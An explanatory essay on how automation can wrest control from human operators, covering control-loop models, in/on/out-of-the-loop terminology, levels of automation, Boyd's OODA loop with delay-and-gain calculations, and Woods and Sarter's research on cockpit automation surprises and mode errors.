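# How automation gains the advantage over human operators: models, evidence and objections

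## What operators control and what it means to lose control

In October 2018 and again in March 2019, the pilots of a Boeing 737 MAX pulled back on the control column to raise the nose while software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people aboard.

Most conflicts between people and automated machines are mild. An operator, the person who runs or supervises an automated system while it works, wants one thing, and the system keeps doing another. This can happen to pilots, drivers and workers in power station control rooms. Researchers disagree about why, and their explanations are hard to compare until we define what an operator controls and what "losing control" means, because the phrase has several meanings.

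### The control loop and the supervisor

A driver who keeps a car in its lane is working a control loop. The driver looks at where the car is, compares that with where it should be, turns the wheel a little, and looks again. A thermostat does much the same with temperature. *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems* (Smith, 1967) describes the loop in engineering terms. The system compares a command with its actual output, and the difference, called the error signal, drives whatever part can reduce the error. The return path makes this a loop, because each action changes the next measurement. If a sensor freezes or the driver looks away, the car keeps moving but nobody is controlling it.

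Engineers began to treat the person as one more component of the circuit during the Second World War. Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, dates the first published models to 1944 in Britain and 1947 in the United States. They described the operators of tanks and aircraft with the same kinds of equations as the machinery. By Smith's day there was a standard formula for a person tracking an unpredictable signal:

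Y = K · e^(−jωτ) · (T_L·jω + 1) / [(T_N·jω + 1) · (T_I·jω + 1)]

Y relates the operator's output to the error he or she sees, for an error that swings back and forth at frequency ω (j is the square root of −1). The gain K is the size of the movement that a given error produces. The delay τ covers nerves and thinking, and is normally between 0.1 and 0.2 seconds. T_N is the lag of the muscles, which engineers usually took as another 0.1 seconds. T_L measures how far the operator anticipates the error by responding to its rate of change, and T_I measures how much he or she smooths it out. People adjust K, T_L and T_I to suit the aircraft without conscious effort, but not instantly. Smith thought the adjustment might take as long as 15 to 30 seconds, which could be catastrophic in an emergency.

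Smith also saw that the formula leaves out how pilots look ahead. An ordinary control loop works from the present error, but a pilot compares the desired state with the state that will come about if nothing changes, and plans a series of actions accordingly.

Control loops can also nest inside one another. *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) uses a standard division of driving into three nested loops. The innermost, steering and braking, runs over milliseconds to seconds. The next, manoeuvres such as changing lanes, runs over seconds to minutes, and the outermost, route choice, runs over minutes to hours. Under direct control, the driver handles all three. Under supervisory control, a computer with its own sensors and motors handles the inner loops, while the operator sets goals, watches, and steps in when something goes wrong. Sheridan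 compares the operator to a manager with a human subordinate.

The move from direct to supervisory control was gradual. In Sheridan's account, the operator first handles the task directly, then works through displays and controls. Next, a computer comes between the operator and the task, at first to improve the displays and run short sequences, and later to close the control loop itself for short periods. In the last step, one person supervises several such machines. Smith had already observed in 1967 that the pilot's main role had changed from stabilizing the aircraft to managing its systems. The drawback of supervising is that operators depend on the machine to carry out their commands and for much of what they know about the situation.

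### In, on and out of the loop

"Man in the loop" thus began as a description of a circuit. Smith's report, subtitled "Man in the Loop", has block diagrams of human operators in control loops. It appeared eleven years before the 1978 diagram of undersea remote control by Sheridan and two colleagues, which Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Humanwashing* may be one of the earliest to show such a loop.

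Merat and colleagues found the phrase "out of the loop" in a 1972 Goodyear Aerospace patent for automated aircraft control, which describes a computer directing the planes with the controller "left out of the loop". Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, later used the phrase to describe an operator who has stopped taking part in control and has lost track of the situation.

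"On the loop" came into use later, largely through military writing. In *Air Force UAS Flight Plan*, a 2009 document on the future of drones, the US Air Force expected that people would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring certain decisions with the power to override them. This referred to a different loop, the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) of the military theorist John Boyd.

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) classifies weapons as in, on or out of the loop. An in-the-loop weapon fires only on a human command. An on-the-loop weapon can select and attack targets by itself, but an operator watches and can override it. An out-of-the-loop weapon needs no human input. Because supervision can be nominal, the report also counts a weapon as "fully autonomous" if its supervision is so limited that the human is on the loop only in name. The US Defense Department's term "autonomous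 weapon system" is broader and covers both supervised and unsupervised weapons, as Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out.

C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets, shows that labels such as "in the loop" don't establish how much control an operator has. A US Army publication describes a human operator who certifies the target, which would put the human in the loop. The military writer Peter Singer, quoted by Human Rights Watch, says the operator has only a veto and half a second to use it.

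Merat and colleagues define the terms differently for driving. A driver is in the loop when physically controlling the car and monitoring the situation, on the loop when only monitoring, and out of the loop when not monitoring, even with both hands on the wheel. These definitions depend mostly on what the operator is paying attention to, whereas the weapons definitions depend on what the operator has the power to do. A soldier who has a working override switch but has stopped watching the screen is therefore on the loop under the weapons definitions and out of it under the driving definitions.

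The phrases have since spread to AI policy, where their meaning has become even looser. *Let Me Take Over* notes that an expert group advising the EU listed "human-in-the-loop" and "human-on-the-loop" among ways to achieve oversight of AI. In such discussions, "the loop" can cover a system's whole life, from development to deployment and beyond.

Wilson and colleagues think the phrase "in the loop" now does harm because people confuse two kinds of loop. To be "in the loop" with a friend is to be kept informed, and normally nobody expects you to do anything. In a control loop, information comes in and instructions go back out. An organisation that puts a human "in the loop" of an AI decision system reassures people by implying that the human has control, though that person may only be receiving information. Wilson and colleagues call this "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, and see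 a legal motive for it. Certain rights under EU data-protection law apply only when a decision rests solely on automated processing, so an organisation may gain by having a person nominally involved.

This short polemical paper does not measure how often the phrase misleads anyone, and it leaves surveys and observation of people at work to future research. Its boldest claim is that deployed decision systems contain no real loop, because outcomes do not routinely flow back to where the information came from. That claim does not apply to aircraft and cars, where the loop is physical. But the paper also advises asking what the person can see, when they can intervene, and whether the intervention has any effect, and this advice applies to cockpits too.

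### Stages and levels of automation

A more precise vocabulary has existed since 2000, when Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a taxonomy of automation. They divided a task into four stages:

- information acquisition, which means sensing and gathering data
- information analysis, which means working out what the data imply
- decision selection, the choice of what to do
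- action implementation, which is doing it

A machine can take over any of these, wholly or in part. For the decision stage they used a ten-level scale, which Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, reproduces. In paraphrase it runs:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the human makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
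| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, and always informs the human afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if its own program calls for that |
| 10 | Decides and acts on everything, and disregards the human |

The important boundary lies between levels 5 and 6. Up to level 5, nothing happens unless the operator acts. From level 6 upwards, the machine acts unless someone stops it, and above level 6 the operator may not be told. These levels describe formal arrangements, not how much control a person has in practice. An operator with half a second to veto and one with half an hour are both at level 6. An operator at level 5 can also have little control in practice. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control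 over autonomous systems*, quote an American delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons, which argued that an operator who approves strikes by reflexively pressing a button exercises "little, if any, judgment".

An ordinary autopilot shows why the stages need separate scores. Suppose a pilot dials in a heading of 270 degrees. The autopilot measures the aircraft's heading, works out the error and moves the control surfaces until the aircraft points west. Automation is at its highest level for action and its lowest for deciding where to go, because the pilot chose the heading unaided. A flight director nearly reverses this. The computer works out and displays how the aircraft should pitch and bank, and the pilot, according to the aviation magazine AVweb, moves the controls to follow. If the crew connects the autopilot to a flight management computer with a stored route, the computer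 chooses each new heading along the way, so automation also rises at the decision stage.

The task has to be defined before it is scored, though. The autopilot holding a heading of 270 degrees decides how steeply to bank, so it scores low on decisions only if the task is choosing the heading.

Researchers sometimes combine the two measures into a single "degree of automation", which counts both how many stages the machine covers and how independently it works in each. This is useful for comparing experiments, but it can give similar totals to machines that cause different problems for operators, such as having to read a badly designed display or having to overpower a motor.

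### Three meanings of "loss of control"

In aviation, loss of control in flight is an accident category for aircraft that leave their intended flight path or normal flight limits, whether because of ice on the wings, a pilot's mistake or something else. The category describes what happened to the aircraft, regardless of who or what was in charge.

Operators lose control when they can no longer make the system do what they intend in time to matter. An override that takes ten seconds to work is no use to an operator who has five. The machine need not be broken. It may be doing exactly what its designers specified, in which case the designers' intentions have prevailed over the operator's. Smith wrote in 1967 that a pilot in command needs enough information to exercise judgement and adequate means to interrupt or alter any automatic function. Smith also described how operators who have lost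 control tend to move the controls to extremes, hoping to produce a pattern they recognise.

Writing about advanced AI often uses "losing control" in a third, much broader sense, to mean that people at large lose the ability to steer outcomes, for example because AI systems act in ways that no person or institution can correct. This need not involve any particular operator, and it could in principle happen while each user still had a working off switch.

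This section concerns operators' loss of control, which often occurs together with the aviation category "loss of control in flight", as it did on the 737 MAX, but either can happen without the other. A pilot flying by hand in cloud may become disoriented and roll the aircraft into a spiral dive while every control responds correctly. This is loss of control in flight, even though no automation has taken control from the pilot. Conversely, an autopilot may fly a stable descent that the crew does not want and cannot stop in time. If the aircraft hits a hillside, investigators will probably classify the accident as controlled flight into terrain.

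There are three main explanations of how operators lose control in this sense. The first is that the machine completes its cycles of observing and acting faster than the operator can, so the operator's corrections come too late. People who give this explanation often borrow Boyd's OODA loop. The second concerns authority. The automation can act strongly without the operator's consent, and it shows too little of what it is doing for the operator to understand it and push back. The third is that after long spells of supervising, the operator has lost track of the situation or lost practice, and is unprepared to take over when the automation fails or disconnects. The distinction matters in practice because the explanations point to different remedies. A designer who blames speed will want to give the operator more time, one who blames authority will weaken the automation or make it easier to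 read, and an airline that blames unpreparedness will have its pilots fly by hand more often.

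## The view that automation wins by deciding faster

A computer can take a measurement, calculate a response and move a control surface several times before a pilot has worked out what a warning light means. This makes speed an appealing explanation for automation's advantage, and the same explanation appears in debates about military AI. Boyd, a former fighter pilot, devised the OODA loop to explain how people beat other people.

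### Boyd's loop and where it came from

Boyd (1927–1997) taught air combat at the US Air Force's Fighter Weapons School, helped design the F-15 and F-16 fighters, and spent much of his retirement giving very long briefings on how to win conflicts. *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (Boyd, 2018), which Air University Press published two decades after his death, sets out the argument in terse slides. *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (Brown and Osinga, 2025) transcribes recordings of him presenting the slides.

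Boyd traced the OODA loop to test flights of the YF-16 and YF-17, two prototype fighters that the Air Force compared in the early 1970s. He wrote this in the margin of a critique from the early 1980s, which Brown and Osinga reproduce, and rejected the popular story that the loop came from the Korean War, where American F-86 fighters fought Soviet-built MiG-15s. Several groups had brought their own computer simulations of air combat to the contest between the prototypes, and Boyd made them predict which aircraft would do better before anyone ran the flight data. Their predictions were right in some areas and wrong in others, and the groups couldn't explain why.

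Boyd concluded that the simulations had missed how quickly an aircraft could switch from one manoeuvre to another. He called these quick switches "fast transients". The accepted advice was to gain energy (height or speed) or at least conserve it, but the test pilots sometimes gave up energy to turn hard for a moment, then regained it.

Boyd used the Korean War to illustrate the same point. By the usual measures the MiG-15 was the more manoeuvrable aircraft, since it climbed, accelerated and sustained turns better than the F-86. Boyd instead compared the two aircraft through the stages of his loop. The F-86 had a bubble canopy that let its pilot see more, which, along with better training, helped the pilot understand the fight and make decisions. In the action stage, the F-86 had the advantage of fully powered hydraulic controls, which Boyd likened to power steering. It could switch quickly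 from one turn into the opposite one while the MiG lagged. The MiG could win if both aircraft stayed in the same turn, but if the F-86 kept reversing, the MiG ended up in front of its guns. Only the controls made the F-86 faster in the ordinary sense, since the canopy and training improved what its pilot saw and understood.

People go through four stages. They observe what is going on around them, orient themselves by forming images and impressions of what they have observed, decide what to do, and act. Then they observe the results and start again. In a later talk, Boyd compared this to science, with the decision as a hypothesis and the action as its test.

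Orientation matters most in Boyd's account. It depends on genetic heritage, cultural tradition, previous experience and unfolding circumstances, and it shapes how people observe, decide and act. Two pilots who look at the same instrument may therefore notice different things and consider different responses, even if their eyes and hands are equally quick.

Boyd didn't draw a diagram until 1995, and it is messier than the familiar circle of four arrows, which isn't his. One arrow, labelled "implicit guidance and control", runs from orientation to action without passing through decision, and another runs back from orientation to observation. Brown and Osinga connect these arrows with the intuitive responses that people build up through long practice. Boyd's example of such intuition was the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky. For a pilot, the direct path to action would cover a drilled response,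 such as pushing the nose down when the wing stalls. It saves the time that deciding takes, provided the pilot has recognised the situation correctly.

### What it means to get inside a loop

Boyd advised his audiences to operate at a faster tempo than their opponents or, "better yet", to get inside their opponents' loop. He evidently thought of these as related but different. Anyone in a fight has to build a mental picture of events, and if events change before the picture is complete, the person responds to a situation that no longer exists. Trying to catch up takes more time, during which events change again. Boyd called the gap between the picture and reality a mismatch, and he wanted to cause as many mismatches as possible. He compared the victim to an employee whose boss hands over a second urgent task halfway through the first, and then a third. On the slides, the opponent who can't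 keep up eventually overreacts to some things and underreacts to others.

Speed is only one way to cause a mismatch. In the briefing that Brown and Osinga transcribed, someone in the audience pointed out that the idea did not require acting first, and Boyd agreed. Relative speed mattered, so one side could be slow as long as it slowed the other down more, for instance by deceiving it. In his view the guerrillas in Vietnam had done this to the Americans: they moved slowly, but their opponents were too disoriented to keep even that pace. Boyd also described an opponent with a fast loop who misreads events and thinks he is winning. Going faster would only lead that opponent to make his mistake sooner.

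So the phrase can mean either that the slower side runs out of time or that one side misunderstands the situation, whatever its speed. In a cockpit, either problem can occur without the other. A pilot may understand exactly what an automatic system is doing but be unable to respond in time. Another may have several minutes but spend them all on the wrong problem because the display misrepresents what the system is doing. Slow responses explain only the first pilot's trouble, and describing both cases as the machine "getting inside the pilot's loop" hides that difference.

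### Giving the machine a loop of its own

*Interactive OODA Processes for Operational Joint Human-Machine Intelligence* (2018) treats the machine as having its own OODA loop, although Boyd liked to tell audiences that machines don't fight wars, people do. Blaha, of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, wrote the paper for NATO's research organisation and wanted military planners to have one vocabulary for people and machines, whether allies or enemies.

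Blaha begins by arguing that running a decision loop faster than another agent's gives only a limited advantage, because people can process information only so fast and predict the future only so well. An agent gains more by modelling the other well enough to foresee its choices. Blaha also reports a suggestion by earlier researchers that the best moment to disrupt an enemy is between its action and its next observation. If the situation changes then, what the enemy sees no longer fits what it has just done.

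The machine's loop has the same four stages. The machine observes through sensors, network messages and other data streams, and transmission bandwidth and the sensors' sampling rate limit how fast it can do so. For orientation, Blaha replaces genetic heritage with chip architecture, cultural tradition with the operating system, and previous experience with stored knowledge and algorithms. Both versions include new information and the analysis and synthesis that combine it with the rest. The machine then chooses among the responses that its programming or training allows, and it may make several decisions in one pass because it can process data in parallel. Its actions mostly alter its own processing or what the operator sees, but it may also aim a camera or steer a vehicle.

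The comparison between operating systems and culture is more a memory aid than a finding, but the exercise shows where a machine could gain time. Electronic hardware can shorten every stage, and making decisions in parallel gets more done in each pass.

Blaha then adds models of the operator to the machine's orientation, which have no counterpart in the human version. These could include simulations of how people perceive and decide, and models of the body. The paper's example is a proposed fighter aircraft with more than 1,000 streams of data about its own condition. With models of the pilot as well, its computers might work out which manoeuvre the pilot is attempting and whether the pilot sounds calm or is about to pass out from lack of oxygen. A machine that can predict the operator's next move can save more time by preparing for it in advance.

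Blaha calls this an asymmetric advantage, because engineers can program a machine to reason like a person but can't program a person to reason like a machine. That seems a little too strong, because pilots learn how their autopilots behave and routinely predict them. A safer claim is that the machine's model of the pilot can be updated many times a second and copied into every aircraft in a fleet, while each pilot has to learn the machine individually. Blaha also warns that if the model is wrong, the machine might draw logical conclusions about the wrong human behaviour.

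The purpose of all this is teamwork. Boyd himself thought that members of a team work together quickly when shared experience has given them similar pictures of the world, and Blaha asks how a person and a machine could get there. The paper describes two arrangements:

- In concurrent loops, the operator and the machine work independently and in parallel, and send each other messages. Each message is just one more thing to observe, so there may be a delay before the other side receives it, and another before it affects a decision. A drone that flies into contested airspace, out of contact with its operator, works this way.
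- In integrated loops, the action of one is the observation of the other. Somebody who manages satellites sees the situation only through the machine, and the machine receives the operator's commands through the interface. If either drops out, the joint loop stops, unless the designers have allowed them to carry on separately.

In integrated loops, the operator cannot begin to observe until the machine has displayed something, so any delay in the machine's reporting adds to the operator's delay. Blaha recommends showing the operator the machine's decisions as well as its actions. This would also help with speed, since an operator who sees a decision before the machine carries it out can start responding sooner.

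The paper provides a vocabulary but measures nothing, so it contains no response times for people or machines. Blaha also points out that Boyd's diagram leaves out tempo, although Boyd talked about it constantly. Other researchers have redrawn the loop to include delays.

### Loops that run at different rates

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), of the British engineering company Synoptix, come closer to the argument about speed in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*. They want designers to find failures of teamwork between people and AI before anyone builds the system. They use OODA², a type of diagram from earlier researchers, in which a person and a machine each follow their own loop, "possibly at significantly differing rates", and exchange information at marked points. The engineer then examines how each exchange could go wrong.

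Their worked example is an imaginary AI assistant for air traffic controllers, inspired by a real incident. In December 2023 a Boeing 787 declared a fuel emergency, and a controller with a heavy and complicated workload missed an opportunity to land it earlier. The imaginary assistant recommends where to fit such an aircraft into the landing order, but its recommendation might keep changing or take the controller too long to understand. After this happens a few times, the controller may start ignoring the assistant or following its advice without understanding it.

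The assistant in this example can only advise, not land anything itself, but it can still cause trouble by producing advice faster than a controller can take it in. This is a useful addition to the speed argument because it places the difficulty in the operator's orientation stage, where Boyd would have looked for it. However, Larwood and colleagues mention the difference in rates in only one clause and give no times for either loop.

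Engineers can add times to the loop with the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which is used in safety engineering to map a system as a web of interdependent activities. In a FRAM version of the loop for landing an aircraft, observing means collecting the airspeed, height, glide path and view outside. Orienting combines these into an estimate of the aircraft's position and speed, and compares the estimate with what the crew expected. Deciding means choosing the thrust or pitch that will remove the difference, called the residual, and acting means moving the controls and checking that the engines and flaps have responded. Each activity can have its own delay, so an engineer can ask what would happen if the radar altimeter's reading arrived half a second late.

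The landing model also includes a rule for abandoning the approach. Airlines commonly require the approach to be stable at 1,000 feet and again at 500 feet above the ground, and if it isn't, the crew must go around. In the model, these checks override the cycle of correction. The results are only as accurate as the delays the engineer puts in, and checking whether those are realistic would require recorded flight data. The model also tends to reduce Boyd's idea of orientation, which includes culture and experience, to subtracting one number from another.

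### How far behind is the operator?

To test the speed view, it helps to say exactly what being slow costs. The time for one trip round the loop is the sum of the four stages:

T = t(observe) + t(orient) + t(decide) + t(act)

A drilled response that takes Boyd's direct path leaves out t(decide). Some machines also overlap the stages, taking a new measurement before they have finished acting on the last one. They act more often than once every T seconds, but each action is still based on a measurement about T seconds old.

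That age is what matters, because the world moves on in the meantime. If some quantity is changing at a rate r, then by the time a person or machine acts on it, the picture is out of date by roughly

r × T

Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that an operator takes one second to notice a change, three to understand it, one to decide and one to act, for a total of six seconds. A machine that does the same in half a second completes 12 cycles in the time the operator completes one. If an aircraft is losing height at 50 feet per second, the altitude the operator is acting on is 300 feet too high by the time the controls move, compared with 25 feet for the machine.

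An operator who knows the rate of descent can allow for it, and Smith observed in the 1960s that pilots do look ahead in this way. But they can't allow for a change in the rate that they haven't noticed. Suppose the rate increases by 5 feet per second every second. Someone who projects the old rate forward will be wrong by half the acceleration times the square of the delay, which is 90 feet for the six-second operator and 7.5 inches for the half-second machine. Looking ahead reduces both errors, but it reduces the machine's by a far larger proportion. The operator's delay is 12 times as long, so the remaining error is 144 times as large.

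Whether 300 feet or 90 feet is a problem depends on how much room the aircraft has below it. An aircraft descending at 50 feet per second with 3,000 feet beneath it has a minute left, enough for ten of the operator's cycles. With 250 feet beneath it, it has five seconds, which is too short for the operator to complete one cycle.

So far the machine and the operator have both been observers, one faster than the other, but in a conflict between them the machine itself causes the change. The error in the operator's picture is then the number of machine cycles missed, multiplied by the change the machine makes in each. Missing twelve one-foot adjustments produces an error of 12 feet, which nobody would notice, while missing twelve 25-foot adjustments produces an error of 300 feet. A large speed advantage is therefore harmless if the machine does very little in each cycle.

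### Why a late correction can make things worse

An out-of-date picture also limits how hard the operator can safely correct. Control engineers have a standard equation for someone who corrects an error on the basis of old information:

dx/dt = −k · x(t − d)

Here x is the error, such as how many feet too low an aircraft is. The delay d is the age of the operator's information, so x(t − d) is the error d seconds ago. The gain k measures how strongly the operator responds. If k is 0.5 per second, an operator who sees an error of 100 feet corrects it at 50 feet per second. The minus sign means that the correction is in the right direction for the error the operator sees, though not necessarily for the current one.

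With no delay, any positive gain works, and a larger one removes the error sooner. With a delay, the error dies away only if

k × d < π/2, or about 1.57

At the limit, the error oscillates with constant amplitude, like cos(ωt). Its rate of change is −ω · cos(ωt − π/2), which the equation requires to equal −k · cos(ωt − ωd). The two match when ω = k and ωd = π/2, so the limit is k × d = π/2.

At that point the delay is exactly a quarter of a swing. The operator corrects hardest in response to the largest error, but that correction arrives a quarter of a swing later, when the error has just reached zero, so it pushes the aircraft out on the other side. If the delay is longer or the correction stronger, each swing is bigger than the one before.

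An operator with a six-second delay must keep the gain below about 0.26 per second. A machine with a half-second delay can go up to about 3.1, or 12 times as high. As another hypothetical example, suppose an aircraft has been flying 100 feet too low and the six-second operator begins to correct with a gain of 0.5, which is above the limit.

For the first six seconds the operator sees an error of 100 feet, because that is what it was six seconds ago, and keeps climbing at 50 feet per second. The aircraft passes the right altitude after two seconds. After six, it is 200 feet too high, and the operator's picture is only beginning to show that it has moved. After eight seconds the picture shows the aircraft at the right altitude, and the operator stops climbing, 250 feet too high. The correction for that overshoot is also late, and takes the aircraft more than 550 feet below the right altitude.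 The operator pushed in a sensible direction at every moment, given what he or she could see. A machine with the same gain and a half-second delay would bring the aircraft to the right altitude without overshooting.

The operator could avoid overshooting by correcting more gently. If k × d stays below about 0.37, the error shrinks without any overshoot. But with a six-second delay, this means a gain of about 0.06, so the operator would begin to correct the 100-foot error at only 6 feet per second. That is fast enough at cruising altitude but too slow near the ground. Because its delay is shorter, a fast machine mostly avoids having to choose between correcting too slowly and risking wild swings.

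People under pressure tend to choose badly. When they move the controls to extremes, as Smith described, they raise k just when confusion has lengthened d. This looks much like the overreaction Boyd hoped to produce in his enemies. The go-around rule makes sense in these terms because it requires the crew to stop chasing the glide path when more vigorous corrections would be dangerous.

The equation assumes that the operator only reacts to old errors, but a skilled operator can also anticipate new ones. The six-second delay is meant to represent somebody who has to notice an unexpected problem, understand it and choose a response. Someone who is already steering normally responds much sooner. Smith's figure for nerves and thinking was 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, which would allow a gain of about 8 or more. The equation also includes only one party making corrections. If a machine is pushing the other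 way, the operator has to be strong enough to overcome it, however quickly they respond.

### What the view predicts

If automation gains the advantage by deciding faster, loss of control should depend on the operator's reaction time relative to the machine's cycle time. Operators should usually keep control if they can respond within a cycle or two, and often lose it if they miss many cycles. Slowing the machine down, or making it pause before it acts again, should help operators keep control even if its power and displays stay the same. Anything that lets the operator respond sooner, such as an earlier warning or a drilled response, should also help.

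Taken literally, the prediction is too broad. An ordinary autopilot completes many decision cycles in the time a pilot completes one, yet on most flights nobody loses control. Supporters of the view need to add that the machine must also change the situation substantially during the cycles the operator misses, and that the operator must have too little room to recover.

Even with those additions, the view can fail when tested on machines that act for a few seconds and then wait several more before acting again. An alert operator has time to observe, decide and respond during the pause. If operators still lose control, how fast the machine decides is a poor explanation, and the cause must lie in how much the machine can do or in what the operators understood about it.

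## The view that operators lose control through machine authority and poor feedback

Even an alert, skilled and quick operator may not know that a machine has changed what it is doing. David Woods and Nadine Sarter, who studied airline pilots at Ohio State University in the early 1990s, think this problem underlies a whole class of accidents. They described cockpit automation as "strong, silent, difficult to direct". After the 737 MAX crashes, Woods returned to the argument with the safety researcher Sidney Dekker. They argue that a machine's speed matters less than how much it is allowed to do without being asked and whether the crew can see and change what it does.

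### Strong, silent and difficult to direct

In *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (*Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*), Dekker and Woods (2024) call automation "strong" when it has a lot of authority. Pilots hand over some of that authority, for instance when they tell the autopilot to climb to a new altitude. Designers grant the rest long before the flight. Envelope protection, for example, is software that can take over from the crew, whether or not they agree, when its inputs indicate that the aircraft is leaving safe limits.

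"Silent" automation has low observability. In 1989 the human-factors researcher Earl Wiener summarized pilots' questions about such systems: what is it doing now, and what will it do next? After a surprise, they also ask why it did that and how they got into this mode. Automation is observable if the crew can answer these questions easily, and just putting the data on a screen doesn't ensure that they can. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, paraphrase a pilot's complaint: "Unless you stare at it, changes can creep in."

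When automation is hard to direct, operators have other questions: how do I get it to do what I want, and how do I stop it from doing this? An off switch helps only with the second. Dekker and Woods want crews to be able to redirect the automation before they resort to flying by hand, because manual control becomes harder, and sometimes impossible, as machines take over more of the work.

The danger comes from combining machine authority with poor feedback. A machine with little authority can do little harm while nobody is watching, and a crew can manage one with more authority if they can see what it is about to do and stop it.

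### The literal-minded machine

In 1950, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about literal-minded machines, which cannot detect whether their model of the world matches the world, and so can act correctly for a situation that does not exist. For example, a thermostat with a hot lamp beneath it will keep the heating off while the house freezes. The thermostat and the boiler both work, and the response would be right if the whole room were as warm as the air around the lamp.

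In Boyd's terms, the machine's picture doesn't match reality, yet the operator loses control. This fits poorly with the idea of a contest between a well-informed machine and a confused human. People also act on false pictures, but a pilot who doubts an instrument can check another one or look out of the window, whereas a machine can make only the comparisons its designers provided for.

Someone outside the system therefore has to recognise that its behaviour is wrong and intervene. Dekker and Woods point out that this person has to move from watching to acting just as the situation becomes abnormal. They trace such mismatches to bad sensor data and hidden connections within software, and find examples in drug infusion and stock trading as well as aviation. Woods (2025) has since extended the warning to AI agents, arguing that more capable software will do more damage when it misbehaves.

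### How an automation surprise develops

An automation surprise occurs when the automation does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they expected. One airline crew described a typical case to Sarter and Woods. They had programmed a cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000, and they didn't update the altitude in the flight management computer. When they reached the point where the computer should have begun the descent, the aircraft flew on level and its speed fell from 280 knots to 190. By the time they worked out why, they were well past that point. The computer then put the aircraft into a descent of 6,000 feet per minute to return to the planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

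Woods and Sarter find the same sequence in many incidents. It starts with a wrong input or a mode change that nobody notices, so the crew is mistaken about how the automation is set up. Nothing looks odd until the automation acts on those settings. Crews then usually notice because the aircraft behaves strangely, and seldom because of the displays. They start to respond late, and have to work out what has happened before they can correct it.

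Meanwhile the crew's workload rises, because they have to monitor, discuss and decide more as the trouble worsens or the tempo increases. Woods and Sarter call this the escalation principle. Any extra work the automation demands, such as searching through pages of a display, tends to fall in the same busy minutes. Earl Wiener had called automation "clumsy" when it helps most in quiet periods and hinders the crew in busy ones. The crew runs short of time in an automation surprise, as in the speed view, but here they lose most of it before they know there is a problem.

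Woods and Sarter say surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediate command, the crew's understanding of it has gaps, and feedback is weak. Most surprises cause nothing worse than embarrassment, but a few become what they call "going sour" accidents, in which people and automation together turn a minor, recoverable event into a disaster. They classify an accident this way if reviewers later say that all the necessary data was available and ask why nobody put it together. This description fits many accident reports, but it cannot predict which flights will go sour because it applies only in hindsight.

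### Modes that change by themselves

Many of these surprises involve modes, the settings that determine how a system behaves and what its controls do. An operator makes a mode error by giving an input that would be right in a different mode from the one the system is in. On one airliner of the time, pilots used the same display to enter either a vertical speed or a descent angle, depending on the mode, and a descent of 2,500 feet per minute looked almost the same on it as one of 2.5 degrees.

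Mode errors on a word processor require the user to do something. Cockpit automation can also change mode without a direct command, because the aircraft has reached a target altitude or because the software is protecting it from an unsafe speed. With these indirect mode changes, a pilot can make a mode error just by failing to notice and intervene. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, use "mode awareness" for the ability to keep track of what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next.

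Sarter and Woods illustrate this problem with the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990. The aircraft was in a mode called open descent, in which the engines go to idle and the automation holds the chosen speed by adjusting the pitch of the nose. The mode also ignores any altitude limits programmed earlier. Pilots could select it deliberately, but it also came on if they entered a lower altitude while the aircraft was levelling off within 200 feet of the previous target. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot entered a lower altitude without realising how close the aircraft was to the old target, and so had no reason to check for a mode change. The crew discovered the problem 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

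### What the cockpit studies found

Sarter and Woods based their view on three studies of the Boeing 737-300 and its flight management system. They sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline and received 135 replies. About two-thirds of the respondents agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that there were modes and features they did not understand. Pilots with at least 1,200 hours on the aircraft were less likely to agree with the second statement, and 67% of them rejected it. When asked for examples, the pilots sent 28 reports of mode changes they had not commanded and 38 about how the computer planned climbs and descents.

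Sarter then watched ten crews training to fly the aircraft. They learned the standard procedures quickly, but largely as recipes, and many still struggled in unfamiliar situations at the end of the course.

For the third study, Sarter and Woods put 20 pilots through an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the aircraft on scheduled services, for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training. The researchers built the flight around the problems they had already identified, and questioned the pilots along the way. Most coped well with routine tasks such as changing the route. They did much worse on the following:

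| Task or question | Result |
|---|---|
| How would you abandon a takeoff at 40 knots? | 16 left out disconnecting the autothrottle |
| Which mode indications will appear during the takeoff run? | 5 named both of the main ones |
| How do you leave approach mode once the aircraft is locked on to the runway's guidance signals? | 3 knew all three ways; 7 knew none |
| At what height does go-around mode become available? | 5 knew |

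The takeoff answer matters because, below 64 knots, the autothrottle drives the thrust levers forward to takeoff power. If a pilot pulls them back and lets go, they advance again. Of the four pilots who remembered to disconnect it, one did so only because he thought it was standard procedure. When the simulated glide-path signal failed during the final descent, some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display where the indications had disappeared.

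These figures don't show how often pilots get into difficulty on ordinary flights, because the sample was small, all the pilots were volunteers, and the researchers chose situations they expected to be hard. For the abandoned takeoff, the pilots only described what they would do, and some said afterwards that they would have held the levers back by hand. Pilots were often unaware of gaps in their knowledge, and this finding seems the most likely to apply beyond one aircraft from the early 1990s. One told the researchers, "I just never thought about this situation." Sarter and Woods blame this lack of awareness partly on displays that don't show what the automation is doing, which can let pilots fly for years without discovering that they have misunderstood it.

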